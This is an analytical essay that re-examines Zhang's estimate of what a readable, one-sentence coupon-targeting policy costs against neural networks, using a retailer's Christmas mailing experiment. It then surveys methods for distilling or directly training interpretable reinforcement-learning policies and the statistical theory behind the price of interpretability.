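Zhang's 23-cent figure comes from a mailing that a large American electronics chain sent before Christmas 2003. Ni, Neslin and Sun (2012) described the mailing in *The ISMS Durable Goods Data Sets* and made the records available to other researchers, but did not name the chain.

### The mailing

At the end of November, the chain picked about half of 176,961 households at random and posted them an offer. Recipients who bought something between 4 and 15 December got $10 off, and 10% off a later purchase before the end of the month. Zhang treats the offer as a plain $10 coupon, so any sales the second discount brought in count towards the coupon's effect. The records also contain about 150 columns on each household's past dealings with the chain, including purchases, returns, extended warranties and responses to earlier promotions.

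The 88,336 households with the offer spent $12.42 on average, and the 88,625 without it spent $9.73. The two groups had made nearly the same number of transactions in the previous year, averaging 1.74 and 1.73, as expected from a random draw. Zhang estimates the increase in spending at $2.68, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from $1.63 to $3.73. At a 45% margin, $2.68 of extra sales is worth $1.21, or 84 cents after postage. On these figures, the chain does better by mailing everyone than by mailing no one, and a targeting policy has to improve on that by choosing which customers to skip.

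Zhang then removed the top 0.29% of customers, roughly 500 people who had each spent more than $800. One reason was that a $10 coupon is unlikely to be why someone spends thousands of dollars. But these customers accounted for about half of all sales. In the cleaned data, mailing everyone earns $2.42 per customer, which implies sales of about $6.20 per customer, compared with $12.42 before the removal.

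Removing people according to what they spent after the mailing can also distort the comparison. Suppose a coupon leads a customer to buy an $820 television instead of a $780 one. Her record is removed, but without the coupon her $780 would have stayed in the data, so the coupon appears to have lost the chain a sale. Spending varied more among households with the offer (a standard deviation of $121, against $104), so more of the biggest spenders may have had coupons. In that case, removing them made the coupon look less effective than it was.

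Zhang used a random 80% of the remaining customers to fit the policies and held back the other 20% to score them.

### What each policy earned

The winning three-clause sentence selects two groups of customers: Christmas shoppers who spent little in spring, and people who spent little in the previous year's holiday promotion. Zhang suggests that the first group save their shopping for the holidays and may be more sensitive to price. Zhang also suggests that the second group used to shop at the chain but forgot about it or went elsewhere, so a coupon might win them back. The second explanation fits badly because everyone in that group had bought something from the chain only a year earlier.

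The policies earned the following amounts on the held-back customers. The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error due to random sampling.

| Policy | Profit per customer | Standard error | Compared with the readable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy DNN | $3.026 | $0.241 | +22.4 cents |
| Causal DNN | $2.919 | $0.279 | +11.7 cents |
| Readable policy (three clauses) | $2.802 | $0.270 | |
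| Causal Forest | $2.778 | $0.260 | −2.4 cents |
| Policy Tree (two levels) | $2.717 | $0.251 | −8.5 cents |
| Lasso | $2.702 | $0.267 | −10.0 cents |
| Mail everyone | $2.419 | $0.227 | −38.3 cents |

The headline gap of 23 cents comes from subtracting the rounded figures, $3.03 and $2.80. Without rounding, the gap is 22.4 cents, or 7.4% of the opaque policy's profit.

The 23-cent cost is also for a three-clause sentence, although Zhang allows readable policies up to five clauses. On the held-back customers, the profit of the best sentence found rose with each added clause until about eight, then fell slightly, so a five-clause sentence would have lowered the cost. The extra profit from going to five clauses was probably modest, since going from two to three added only 3.5 cents.

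### Seven per cent or thirty-seven

The 7.5% is a share of the total profit from these customers in December, and much of that profit doesn't depend on targeting. Customers who would have bought a television anyway add to the profit of every policy, including one that chooses customers at random.

Another measure is the share of the gain from targeting that the readable policy gives up. The opaque policy earns 60.7 cents more than mailing everyone, and the readable one earns 38.3 cents more, so the readable policy gives up about 37% of the gain. Zhang reports the same comparison in terms of what is recovered, with the readable policy recovering 62% of what the firm would lose by mailing everyone.

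The share of total profit is more useful to a firm deciding whether it can afford a readable policy, while the share of the gain is more useful to a firm deciding whether targeting is still worthwhile when the policy must be readable.

The 7.5% also depends on how Zhang cleaned the data. If Zhang had kept the 500 big spenders, and the two policies had treated them alike, the gap would still have been about 22 cents. But profit per customer would have been nearly twice as high, so the gap would have been around 4%.

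The 37% depends on the 61-cent gain, which looks too large. The opaque policy skips about 81% of customers, saving 37 cents of postage on each, or 30 cents per customer averaged over everyone. The other 31 cents can only come from skipped customers who would have spent less with a coupon than without one, by about 83 cents each on average.

A coupon can lower recorded sales because someone who would have bought anyway now pays $10 less. But with 3.6% of customers buying, that accounts for about 36 cents per customer, and the second discount would add little. The rest of the drop is probably chance or a side effect of removing the big spenders. If the true gain from targeting is smaller than 61 cents and the 22-cent gap is right, the readable policy gives up more than 37% of that gain.

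### Similar profits, different customers

The two policies mail to almost the same number of people, but mostly not to the same people. Zhang gives these counts:

| | Opaque policy mails | Opaque policy doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Readable policy mails** | 9,997 | 18,762 | 28,759 |
| **Readable policy doesn't** | 19,491 | 110,556 | 130,047 |
| **Total** | 29,488 | 129,318 | 158,806 |

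The policies make the same decision for 75.9% of customers. That sounds like a lot, but most of it is agreement about whom to skip, and two unrelated policies would agree nearly as often. The readable policy mails to 18.1% of customers and the opaque one to 18.6%. If each had chosen its customers at random, they would have agreed on

0.181 × 0.186 + 0.819 × 0.814 ≈ 70%

of them. A policy of mailing nobody would have agreed with the opaque policy 81.4% of the time, more often than the sentence does.

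The one-sentence policy would mail coupons to 34% of the 29,488 customers whom the opaque policy would mail. Mailing the same number of people at random would have reached 18% of them. The sentence therefore captures some of the pattern the network learned, but a shop that switched from the network to the sentence would stop sending coupons to two thirds of the customers who had been getting them.

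The readable policy mails to 18,762 customers whom the opaque one skips, and skips 19,491 whom the opaque one mails. These numbers have to be close whenever the two policies mail to about the same number of people, because the difference between them, 729, is exactly the difference between the policies' totals. Zhang reads the table more favourably, concluding from the closeness that the readable policy captures similar differences between customers, only less finely, but the numbers would be just as close if the policies had no customers in common.

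The entire 22.4-cent gap comes from the 24.1% of customers whom the policies treat differently, a net 93 cents for each of them. That is a small loss per head for the chain, but the choice of policy determines whether each of these customers gets $10 off.

The table covers 158,806 customers, almost exactly 90% of those left after the big spenders were removed, which matches neither the 80% used for fitting nor the 20% held back. The standard errors also suggest that the test set was smaller than 20%. With about 35,000 test customers, average sales of $6.20 and no purchase above $800, the standard error for mailing everyone could be at most 24 cents, and only if every buyer had spent exactly $800. Zhang reports 22.7 cents, close to that limit, even though the median purchase was $149.99. A test set of about 17,600 customers, the remaining 10%, would fit the reported figure much better.

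### A margin of error for the gap

Each profit in Zhang's comparison has a standard error of around 25 cents, which is more than the difference in profit between the two policies. Zhang reports that after three clauses, the readable policy's profit is not significantly different from the network's.

Both policies are scored on the same held-back customers, so the separate standard errors aren't enough to work out how uncertain the gap is. If the two profits came from unrelated groups of customers, the standard error of the gap would be about 36 cents. But with shared customers, the error in the gap comes only from those whom the policies treat differently. When a customer whom both policies would mail happens to buy an expensive camera, her purchase raises both scores equally and doesn't change the gap.

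Zhang gives no standard error for the gap itself. The following is a rough estimate from the published figures, not Zhang's own result.

Inverse propensity weighting counts each matching customer twice, and a customer has a 50% chance of matching any given policy. Leaving out the postage, which is small next to a purchase, a customer who spends Y adds 2mY to a policy's score half the time. The average square of her contribution is therefore

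½ × (2mY)² = 2m²Y².

Now take the gap. If the policies treat her alike, she contributes nothing. If they treat her differently, what happened to her in the experiment matches exactly one of them, so she always moves the gap by 2mY in one direction or the other. With q as the share of customers whom the policies treat differently, the average square is

q × (2mY)² = 4q·m²Y².

That is 2q times as large as for a single policy. Standard errors go with the square root, so

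standard error of the gap ≈ √(2q) × standard error of one policy = √(2 × 0.241) × 25 cents ≈ 17 cents.

The 95% interval for the cost of explanation extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly −12 to +57 cents. If the two policies really earned the same, a gap of at least 22 cents in either direction would occur about one time in five.

A negative value in the range would mean that the sentence is better than the network, and therefore that the network was not the best opaque policy. At the other end of the range, 57 cents would be 19% of the opaque policy's profit and nearly all of its estimated gain from targeting.

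The estimate assumes that the customers the policies disagree about spend like everyone else. They probably spend more, because one of the policies picked each of them based on past purchases. If their average squared spending were twice the average for all customers, the standard error would be about 25 cents and the interval would be roughly −26 to +71 cents. The formula uses the reported standard errors, so it doesn't depend on whether the test set was a fifth of the customers or a tenth.

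The same formula casts some doubt on whether targeting helped at all. The readable policy treats 82% of customers differently from a policy of mailing everyone, so its 38-cent lead has a standard error of about 32 cents. The true standard error may be lower, since the skipped customers probably buy less than average. Even so, Zhang's statement that the firm does "notably better" with this policy than by mailing everyone is stronger than the data support.

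None of these margins accounts for chance in how the policies were fitted. Fitting them to a different random 80% of the customers might have produced a different sentence and a different network. The choice between sentences can be very close, as it was when the greedy and exhaustive searches for a two-clause sentence nearly tied.

Narrowing the interval to 5 cents either side would take nearly 50 times as many test customers. An easier improvement is to rotate the held-back group, so that every customer serves once as a test case for policies fitted to the others. With five groups, this would reduce the standard error to about 8 cents. The result would also apply to the two methods of finding a policy, rather than to one particular sentence and network, because each rotation could produce a new sentence and a new network.

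### How the benchmark was chosen

The cost of explanation also depends heavily on which opaque policy is used as the benchmark. It is 12 cents, or 4%, against Causal DNN, but −2 cents against Causal Forest, which Zhang describes as a commonly used, state-of-the-art method in applied economics and marketing. On these figures, a chain that already used Causal Forest would lose nothing by replacing its 2,000 decision trees with a one-sentence policy.

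The cost is defined relative to the most profitable opaque policy, so 23 cents is the right comparison if Policy DNN is the best of the four. But Zhang identified it as the best from its score on the held-back customers, then used the same score to calculate the cost. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because luck often helped put it on top. The readable policy's score doesn't have this bias, because the search for the sentence used only the other customers.

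A simple case gives an idea of how large the bias could be. Suppose all four opaque models would truly earn the same, and any two of them disagreed about as many customers as Policy DNN and the sentence do. The standard error of the gap between any two would then be 17 cents. For four equally good models, statistical theory gives the winner's average excess as

1.03 × 17/√2 ≈ 12 cents.

That is more than half of the measured performance loss. The four models are presumably not equally good, and the bias shrinks the further the best one is ahead of the others, but it still pushes the estimate upwards. Zhang could have avoided it by choosing among the opaque models on part of the fitting data and scoring only the winner on the held-back customers.

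Scoring the policies on the customers used to fit them would have been a much worse mistake. On those customers, Policy DNN earns $3.84 and the sentence earns $2.76, which Zhang reports as a cost of explanation of $1.09. On the held-back customers, the network's profit is 81 cents lower and the sentence's is 4 cents higher, which shrinks the gap by nearly four fifths. The network had fit many patterns that were only noise, and a three-clause sentence can capture few of them.

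### One retailer, one Christmas

Zhang attributes the readable policy's good performance to "limited treatment heterogeneity", meaning that the coupon affects different customers in much the same way. When customers respond alike, a policy gains little from telling them apart, so a policy written as a sentence does nearly as well as a neural network. Zhang expects opaque policies to outperform readable ones where responses vary more, or where the firm has enough data to detect complicated patterns.

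It is hard to tell from this experiment whether the coupon affects everyone alike or has varying effects hidden by noise. The margin of error on the coupon's effect is about $1.05 either way for all 176,961 households together, and about $3.30 for a group one tenth that size. Removing the big spenders might halve the smaller group's margin, but the threshold for mailing is only 82 cents of extra sales. The coupon's effect could therefore be well above the threshold in some groups and well below it in others without the difference being detectable by any method. A larger experiment might let the network detect such differences and increase the performance that a readable policy gives up.

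The cost also depends on the 45% profit margin, which Zhang assumed. The two policies differ by about 50 cents of sales per customer. At a 30% margin, their profits would differ by 15 cents per customer, although a firm with that margin would fit new policies and might find a different gap.

The outcome covers only December, so if the coupon led someone to buy a camera before Christmas instead of in January, the purchase counts as an extra sale. Ni and colleagues point out that the data contain no week-by-week purchase histories, so researchers can't trace such shifts. A policy that mostly leads people to buy earlier could therefore score as well as one that brings in new purchases, and nobody knows whether the network or the sentence shifts more purchases this way.

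Zhang calls the application a proof of concept. It shows that a firm can measure how much performance a readable policy gives up with the kind of experiment many retailers already run, and that a one-sentence policy can perform so similarly to a neural network that the difference is hard to detect in a test of this size. Estimating the typical loss for coupon policies would require many such experiments, with different products, seasons and customers, and most would need to be larger than this one.

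## Learning a readable policy from data or copying it from an opaque one

Zhang found the winning sentence by scoring candidate sentences on the experiment's own data. A firm that already has a trained network could instead look for the sentence that best imitates the network, an approach called distillation. Zhang argues that the direct search is more profitable. Researchers who train policies for games and robots usually use distillation, training a network first and then copying it into a readable form. The choice of method matters because a weak readable policy makes the performance lost to explanation look larger than it is.

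### Zhang's argument and test

The direct search picks the sentence with the highest estimated profit among all sentences of a given length. The copied sentence is one of those sentences, so its estimated profit can't be higher:

Π̂(direct) = max Π̂(s) over all sentences s ≥ Π̂(copy).

Zhang adds that where the network misjudges customers, a copy will misjudge them too.

To test this, Zhang copied Policy DNN into a three-clause sentence. Under the copy, customers get a coupon if, in the last two years, they bought many items at Christmas or many back-to-school items, or if they bought nothing during an "Expo" promotion two years ago. Only the Christmas clause also appears in the directly learned sentence. The copy earned $2.59 on the held-back customers, and the directly learned sentence earned $2.80.

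Zhang's table lists the copy's cost of explanation as 53 cents. But in the same table the network earns $3.03, which is 44 cents more than the copy's $2.59. Zhang doesn't explain the 9-cent discrepancy. Even at 44 cents, the cost is nearly double that of learning a readable policy from data.

The 21-cent difference between the two sentences could easily be chance. By the rough standard-error formula above, it would reach two standard errors only if the sentences disagreed about fewer than 9% of customers, and they probably disagree about far more. In the retailer's data, 97% of customers bought nothing in the previous November. If the Expo promotion drew similarly few buyers, the copy's last clause alone would cover almost everyone, whereas the network mails to less than a fifth of customers. Either the printed sentence contains a mistake or it is a very poor copy of the network.

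### Winning on old customers and on new ones

Zhang's inequality holds for the customers used to fit the sentence, but only if the search is exhaustive. It may not hold for new customers, because the sentence that ranked first on the original customers may have done so partly by luck.

Zhang also supports direct search by pointing out that the greedy two-clause sentence earned more on new customers than the two-level Policy Tree ($2.72), which relies on Causal Forest estimates. But the exhaustive search found the two-clause sentence with the highest estimated profit, and that sentence earned only $2.68.

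Copying a policy from an opaque model can help because the model smooths out noise, but only if it removes more noise than it adds bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that one sentence would earn 5 cents more than another, and that the experiment measures the gap with a standard error of 8 cents. An analyst who compares the sentences directly will pick the worse one about one time in four. If using a network's estimates of how each customer responds cuts the standard error to 3 cents, the analyst will choose wrongly only one time in twenty. But if the network is also biased by 10 cents in favour of the worse sentence, the analyst will choose wrongly nineteen times in twenty.

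### What Zhang's copying method measures

Zhang's copying method looks for the sentence with the smallest loss, defined as

loss = Σ |wᵢ| over all customers whom the two policies treat differently,

where wᵢ is customer i's contribution to the estimated profit if the policy mails her a coupon, minus her contribution if it doesn't. Zhang treats this sum as equal to the difference in total profit between the policies. The two are equal only if every disagreement favours the same policy.

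Take two customers. A coupon would add $2 of profit for customer A and $1 for customer B, and the network mails only to A, earning $2. Even if the weights were exactly right, the loss would rank the sentences badly:

| Sentence | Profit | Shortfall against the network | Copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail neither | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| Mail only B | $1 | $1 | $3 |
| Mail both | $3 | −$1 | $1 |

If only "mail neither" and "mail only B" can be written as sentences, the copying method chooses "mail neither", which earns less. "Mail both" incurs a loss of $1 for correcting the network's mistake. If the method minimised the shortfall in total profit instead, it would choose the most profitable sentence whenever the network earned more than any of them. It would then be the same as direct search, as Zhang's proof shows.

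The weights are also wrong. In the experiment, each customer either got a coupon or didn't, so wᵢ depends mainly on how much she spent. A customer who would buy a $500 television with or without a coupon has a wᵢ of $449.26 if she got one and −$450 if she didn't. The average is −37 cents, which is the true effect of mailing her a coupon. The copying loss drops the minus sign, so she counts for about $450 either way.

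Another customer buys a $20 kettle only if she gets a coupon. Her wᵢ is $17.26 with a coupon and zero without one, which averages to $8.63, the true gain. The copying loss gives the television buyer about 52 times as much weight as her, although the decision about the kettle buyer matters far more. Across the whole experiment, the 3.6% of customers who bought anything account for more than 90% of the weight.

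The copy also had less data to learn from. Zhang trained the opaque network on 40% of the customers and fitted the copy on another 40%, while the direct search used all 80%. Zhang's method of calculating standard errors requires this split, but copying doesn't.

The test is therefore weak evidence about copying in general. A better method for coupons would score each sentence using an opaque model's estimated effects, adding up m·β̂(x) − c over the customers the sentence selects. This needs a model such as Causal DNN, since Policy DNN's output isn't a reliable estimate of extra sales.

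### Why policies for games usually have a teacher

In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy by trial and reward. It takes an action, the situation changes, and it acts again. A reward may arrive only many steps later.

This makes direct search much harder than it is for coupons. Zhang could score thousands of sentences on one set of records, because each customer had a 50% chance of matching any given policy. In a game of 200 moves with two possible actions each, a random player would match a given policy on every move only once in 2²⁰⁰ games, so the researcher has to play new games to score each candidate.

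Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a widely used method called VIPER, which copies a trained network into a decision tree. It works as follows:

1. The network plays several games, and VIPER records every situation and the action the network took.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these records, concentrating on situations where a mistake would be costly.
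3. The tree plays several games. For each situation it reaches, VIPER records what the network would have done there.
4. VIPER adds these records to the earlier ones and fits a new tree.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 many times, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in testing.

Step 3 is needed because a tree makes mistakes the network wouldn't, and these lead to situations the network never reaches in its own games. A tree fitted only to those games would have no examples of how to recover. DAGGER, an earlier method, already included this step. VIPER added the weighting by how much a mistake hurts performance.

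To measure that cost, let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then letting the network play on. Let V(s) be the total reward if the network makes this move too. The weight of a situation is

V(s) − min Q(s, a) over all actions a,

which is what the worst possible action would lose. In the video game Pong, where a player moves a paddle to return a ball, suppose a point won counts 1 and a point lost −1. While the ball is far away, the worst move might lower the expected result from 0.90 to 0.88, so the weight is 0.02. Just before the ball passes the paddle, the worst move might lower it from 0.90 to −1, a weight of 1.90. The tree then learns mostly from situations of the second kind.

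The network thus provides a label for any situation, as often as needed, and an estimate of how much reward each mistake would lose, both of which the coupon experiment lacks. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) for the tree's own actions, over the situations it visits, equals its expected shortfall in reward, whereas Zhang's copying loss does not measure that shortfall.

They also construct a game in which agreement with the network is a very bad guide to how well a policy performs. A policy that disagrees with the network in a single situation earns nothing, while another that disagrees almost everywhere earns nearly the full reward.

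In Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final decisions combined) that won every point, as the network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. Both trees used the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the raw image. In cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one question and two actions got a perfect score of 200. An older method of training trees without a teacher reached 104 after 200,000 attempts.

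Replacing the network with a tree did not reduce performance on these tasks. But Bastani and colleagues aimed to let software check the policies, and nobody could take in 769 nodes at once. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Copying a policy into a tree is harder when the tree must be small. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) observes that a copied tree performs poorly when no tree of the allowed kind can approximate the teacher well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. One likely reason is that a teacher network can rely on precise corrections that a small tree can't make. The best small tree might use a more cautious strategy, which the network never demonstrates.

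### Training small trees directly

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree in the same kind of small steps used to train a neural network. The tree chooses actions through ordinary yes-or-no tests, but when SYMPOL calculates how to improve the tree, it treats the results of those tests as if they varied smoothly. A separate neural network estimates future rewards during training, but the finished policy doesn't need it.

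They compared SYMPOL's trees with trees copied from a network by a simplified version of VIPER. In a separate comparison, full VIPER did about as well as the simplified version for small trees. SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average, and the larger of two sizes of copied tree had 291.6. Higher scores are better, including where they are negative:

| Task | Trained directly | Copied | Neural network |
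|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swing up a two-jointed arm | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Swing up and balance a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Land a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |

On the arm and the car, the two kinds of tree performed about equally well and close to the network. On the pendulum, the tree scored 132 points below the network when trained directly and 663 below when copied from it. On the spacecraft, the gaps were 298 and 391 points, so most of the gap remained even without copying.

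In one grid-world task, where the agent must get past lava, the directly trained tree scored 0.953, the copied tree 0.799 and the network 0.760. The network was too weak a benchmark, since the directly trained tree outscored it.

### When copying works better

Copying can work well if the copy starts large and is then pruned. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves (final decisions). On one version of the spacecraft task, the tree scored 233 and the network it copied scored only 149, perhaps because the tree didn't reproduce quirks the network had picked up in training. On half-cheetah, however, the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, a loss of 44%.

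Their most successful pruning method removes the branches that the policy uses least, then restores any whose removal lowers the score too much in further games. On a version of the spacecraft task with continuous engine control, a tree with 32 leaves averaged 206, or 78% of the teacher's score. The averages are noisy, since a tree with 126 leaves averaged only 164. Pruning is also a form of direct optimisation, because it evaluates each change by the reward rather than by agreement with the teacher.

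The 32-leaf tree did far better than either of the spacecraft trees in the table above, but the results aren't directly comparable because the tasks and teachers differ. Marton and colleagues also point out that the copying method Ringer and Tokic adopted allows a single question to combine several measurements. Such a question can express more than "is the speed above 2?", but it is harder to read.

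In *Information Templates*, Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025) studied policies that decide which facts to gather before making a prediction, such as which of 50 questions to ask someone taking a personality test. Their copied trees performed better than SYMPOL's at similar numbers of leaves. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because the copied trees chose among useful sets of questions, while SYMPOL's chose one question at a time. When Huang and colleagues limited their own trees to single questions, performance fell, so part of the advantage came from the sets.

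A copy can also help people understand the teacher, even if a different readable policy would perform better. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) copy an opaque policy into a linear one, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the measurements. Their method rewards agreement with the teacher, especially on actions that affect later rewards. It needs only a fixed set of recorded games, so the teacher doesn't have to label new situations.

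In a trading simulation by Dispoto and colleagues, a readable policy copied from an opaque one earned almost as much profit as the original. The copy revealed a simple rule of buying when the quantity bid for at the best price exceeds the quantity on offer, and selling when it is smaller. The rule was profitable in a market without transaction costs. The researchers didn't compare the copy with a linear policy trained directly on the price data, so their result doesn't show which would have earned more.

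They also derive a guarantee on how much reward the copy can lose, but it is very loose. It includes a penalty of

γ/(2(1 − γ)³) × δ²,

where γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, and δ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any situation, added up over actions. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of δ² is 495,000. If each step earns at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, and the penalty exceeds that once δ passes about 0.014. The guarantee is therefore informative only for a nearly perfect copy.

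### Searching for programs without a teacher

A readable policy can also be a short computer program. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) search for programs that schedule jobs on factory machines. Each program uses if-then statements to choose among five standard scheduling rules, such as "do the shortest task next". The conditions are weighted sums of five measures, including the share of machines that are free.

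Their method, ProRL, makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the weights of each new version, and keeps the version that finishes all the jobs soonest. It uses no teacher. They limited the programs to four levels of conditions. The figures below show how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones:

| Jobs × machines | ProRL's program | Network choosing among the same five rules | Best of the other neural schedulers |
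|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 9.14% | 16.96% | 6.50% |
| 50 × 15 | 5.81% | 13.95% | 2.70% |
| 100 × 20 | 1.02% | 7.06% | 1.70% |

The neural schedulers in the last column, which build or improve schedules themselves, are a better benchmark for the readable policy than the network that chooses among the same rules. The readable policy does about three percentage points worse than these schedulers on the two smaller sets of problems and no worse on the largest. It seems to produce better schedules than the network does.

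Direct search suits this task because it needs only one score for a whole schedule, the finishing time. A network has to learn which decisions were good, which is hard when the score comes only at the end. After 100 trial schedules per problem, the programs ProRL found by direct search already beat the rule-choosing network, which had 10,000.

But ProRL fits a new program to each scheduling problem, so these results don't show how well one program would work on problems it wasn't fitted to. The programs are also less readable than Zhang's sentences. One that Hu and colleagues print has only two conditions, but each is a sum with six numerical coefficients, which a factory worker could hardly apply without a calculator.

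A language model could take over proposing programs. If a search then kept those that earned the most, the policy would still be learned directly, and the finished program could run without the language model. If the language model made each decision itself, the policy would be opaque, however clear its instructions were. Hu and colleagues used a language model only to describe a finished program in words. This description is a post hoc explanation and can be wrong, but readers can check it against the program.

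### Which route gives the lower cost

Direct learning probably gives up less performance when every candidate policy is easy to score from the data and the readable policies are too simple to imitate a network well. Both conditions hold for one-sentence coupon policies, which supports Zhang's advice even though the proof and the test are weaker than they look. Copying works better when rewards come late, candidates are hard to test, and the teacher is good enough to label unlimited examples. The readable policy must also be complex enough to imitate the teacher, which is why VIPER's large trees lost so little performance.

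An analyst measuring how much performance a readable policy gives up can try searching for one directly, copying an opaque policy, and improving the copy using the reward it actually earns. The analyst can then pick the best result on one set of held-back data and measure the loss on another. If the same set were used for both, luck in picking the winner would make the loss look smaller than it is.

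## Why the price is near zero in some problems and large in others

A decision tree with a single question can balance a pole on a cart as well as a neural network, but a tree with up to 1,024 leaves scored 44% lower than the network when controlling a simulated running robot. The gap varies partly because the best possible readable policy falls much further short of the best opaque one in some problems than in others. The amount of data also matters, because an opaque policy usually needs more of it to perform as well as it can.

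Researchers often call the cost of explanation the price of interpretability. Studies measure this gap in different units, such as accuracy or months of employment.

### Approximation error and estimation error

A class is the set of policies an analyst is willing to consider, such as all one-sentence coupon policies or all neural networks of a certain size. A restricted class may not include the best possible policy. Its approximation error is how much worse its best member performs than that policy.

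The analyst may also fail to find the best member, because a worse policy can look better by chance in a finite sample. The resulting loss is called the estimation error.

A large enough neural network can imitate almost any policy, so its approximation error is close to zero. The difference between what the two fitted policies earn is then

measured price = approximation error of the readable class − (estimation error of the opaque policy − estimation error of the readable policy).

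If both policies were the best of their kind, the bracketed term would be zero and the price would equal the approximation error. In practice, the analyst fits both policies to a sample, and the opaque policy usually has the larger estimation error, which lowers the measured price.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) show why the price varies between problems, without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has sorted the available models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, and that the analyst must choose an interpretable one. The interpretable models are a subset of the available ones, so their approximation error is at least as large as the full set's. The subset also has fewer ways to fit noise, so its worst possible overfitting is no greater. The price is positive, zero or negative depending on which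 effect is stronger. DARPA's graph of a trade-off and Rudin's examples without one can therefore both be right, for different problems.

The argument holds only if analysts decide which models count as interpretable without looking at the training data. An analyst breaks this condition by fitting a model and then accepting it as interpretable because its conclusions look sensible.

### How complexity and sample size set the estimation error

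Statisticians often measure a class's flexibility by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible combination of decisions. One example is the class of policies that mail a coupon to everyone who spent more than t dollars last year. For a single customer, either decision is possible with a suitable t. For two customers who spent $50 and $100, no policy in the class mails a coupon to the first and skips the second. The VC dimension of this class is therefore 1.

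The more flexible the class, the more a model's error rate in the sample may differ from its error rate on new cases. Let V be the VC dimension and n the number of cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest such difference for any model in the class is at most

constant × √((V + log(1/δ)) / n).

The estimation error is at most twice this amount, because the chosen model may look better than it is while the best model looks worse than it is. Quadrupling the data roughly halves this upper limit.

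Zhang's data allow about 6.5 billion three-clause sentences. Producing every combination of decisions for V customers takes 2^V different policies. Because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, which is more than the number of sentences, their VC dimension is at most 32. If the VC dimension of Zhang's network is about 2,100, the same as its number of parameters, its limit would be about eight times the sentences' limit for the same customers.

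An invented example shows what this does to a measured price. Suppose the best opaque policy would earn a shop 40 cents more per customer than the best readable one. Suppose also that the estimation error in dollars is 0.6 × √(V/n), with V equal to 3,600 for the opaque class and 100 for the readable one. The estimation errors are then 36/√n and 6/√n, so

measured price = 0.40 − 30/√n.

| Customers in the sample | Approximation error | Extra estimation error of the opaque policy | Measured price |
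|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $0.40 | $0.60 | −$0.20 |
| 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.40 | $0.03 | $0.37 |

With 2,500 customers, the shop would do better with the readable policy. The two policies break even at 5,625 customers, and the opaque policy is clearly better with a million. Three analysts could therefore correctly report different prices for the same shop and the same kinds of policy if each used a different one of these customer counts.

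Real estimation errors can be far below the theoretical limit, which allows for the worst possible data. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the error may also shrink faster, in proportion to V/n rather than its square root, when a class contains an almost perfect model. Ignoring constants, such a class with V = 3,600 would have an estimation error of 0.0036 after a million cases, while a class with V = 100 but no almost perfect model would have an error of 0.01. In such a problem the opaque policy has both the lower approximation error and the lower estimation error.

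A readable policy can also lose performance because good readable rules are hard to find. One example is the class of rules with three alternatives, each a string of conditions joined by "and", such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". Computer scientists have proved that no fast algorithm can reliably learn such rules in this form, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. A fast algorithm does exist if the rule can instead be written as a long list of conditions of the form "u or v or w", all joined by "and". With 150 yes-or-no columns, there are 27 million such conditions. The long version can make exactly the same decisions as the short one, so the readable class has no approximation error here. But nobody could read the long version, and learning it takes more data.

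### A price for each length of explanation

How much accuracy a readable model gives up depends on how long an explanation people will accept. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) measure that length by counting the steps it takes to explain a model. A step is a change small enough to explain at once, such as adding one question to a decision tree or changing one number in a weighted sum. For each number of steps, they look for the most accurate model. Plotting accuracy against the number of steps gives a frontier, which shows how much accuracy each extra step adds.

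One example is the prediction of average test scores at Californian schools. The starting point is an existing model that uses only the percentage of pupils who qualify for subsidised lunches, and this model is updated in four steps. The error is the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores, on a rescaled measure.

| Step | Change to the model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Subsidised lunches only | 0.122 |
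| 1 | Add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| 2 | Reduce the weight on subsidised lunches | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add the percentage of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |
| No limit | Best weighted sum of all the features | 0.095 |

The four steps achieve 0.025 of the possible 0.027 improvement, or 93%, so the price of stopping there is 0.002. Stopping after two steps would give up 0.022, although a path designed for only two steps could do better. The first step brings almost no gain and mainly prepares for later ones, so a greedy search would probably have started differently.

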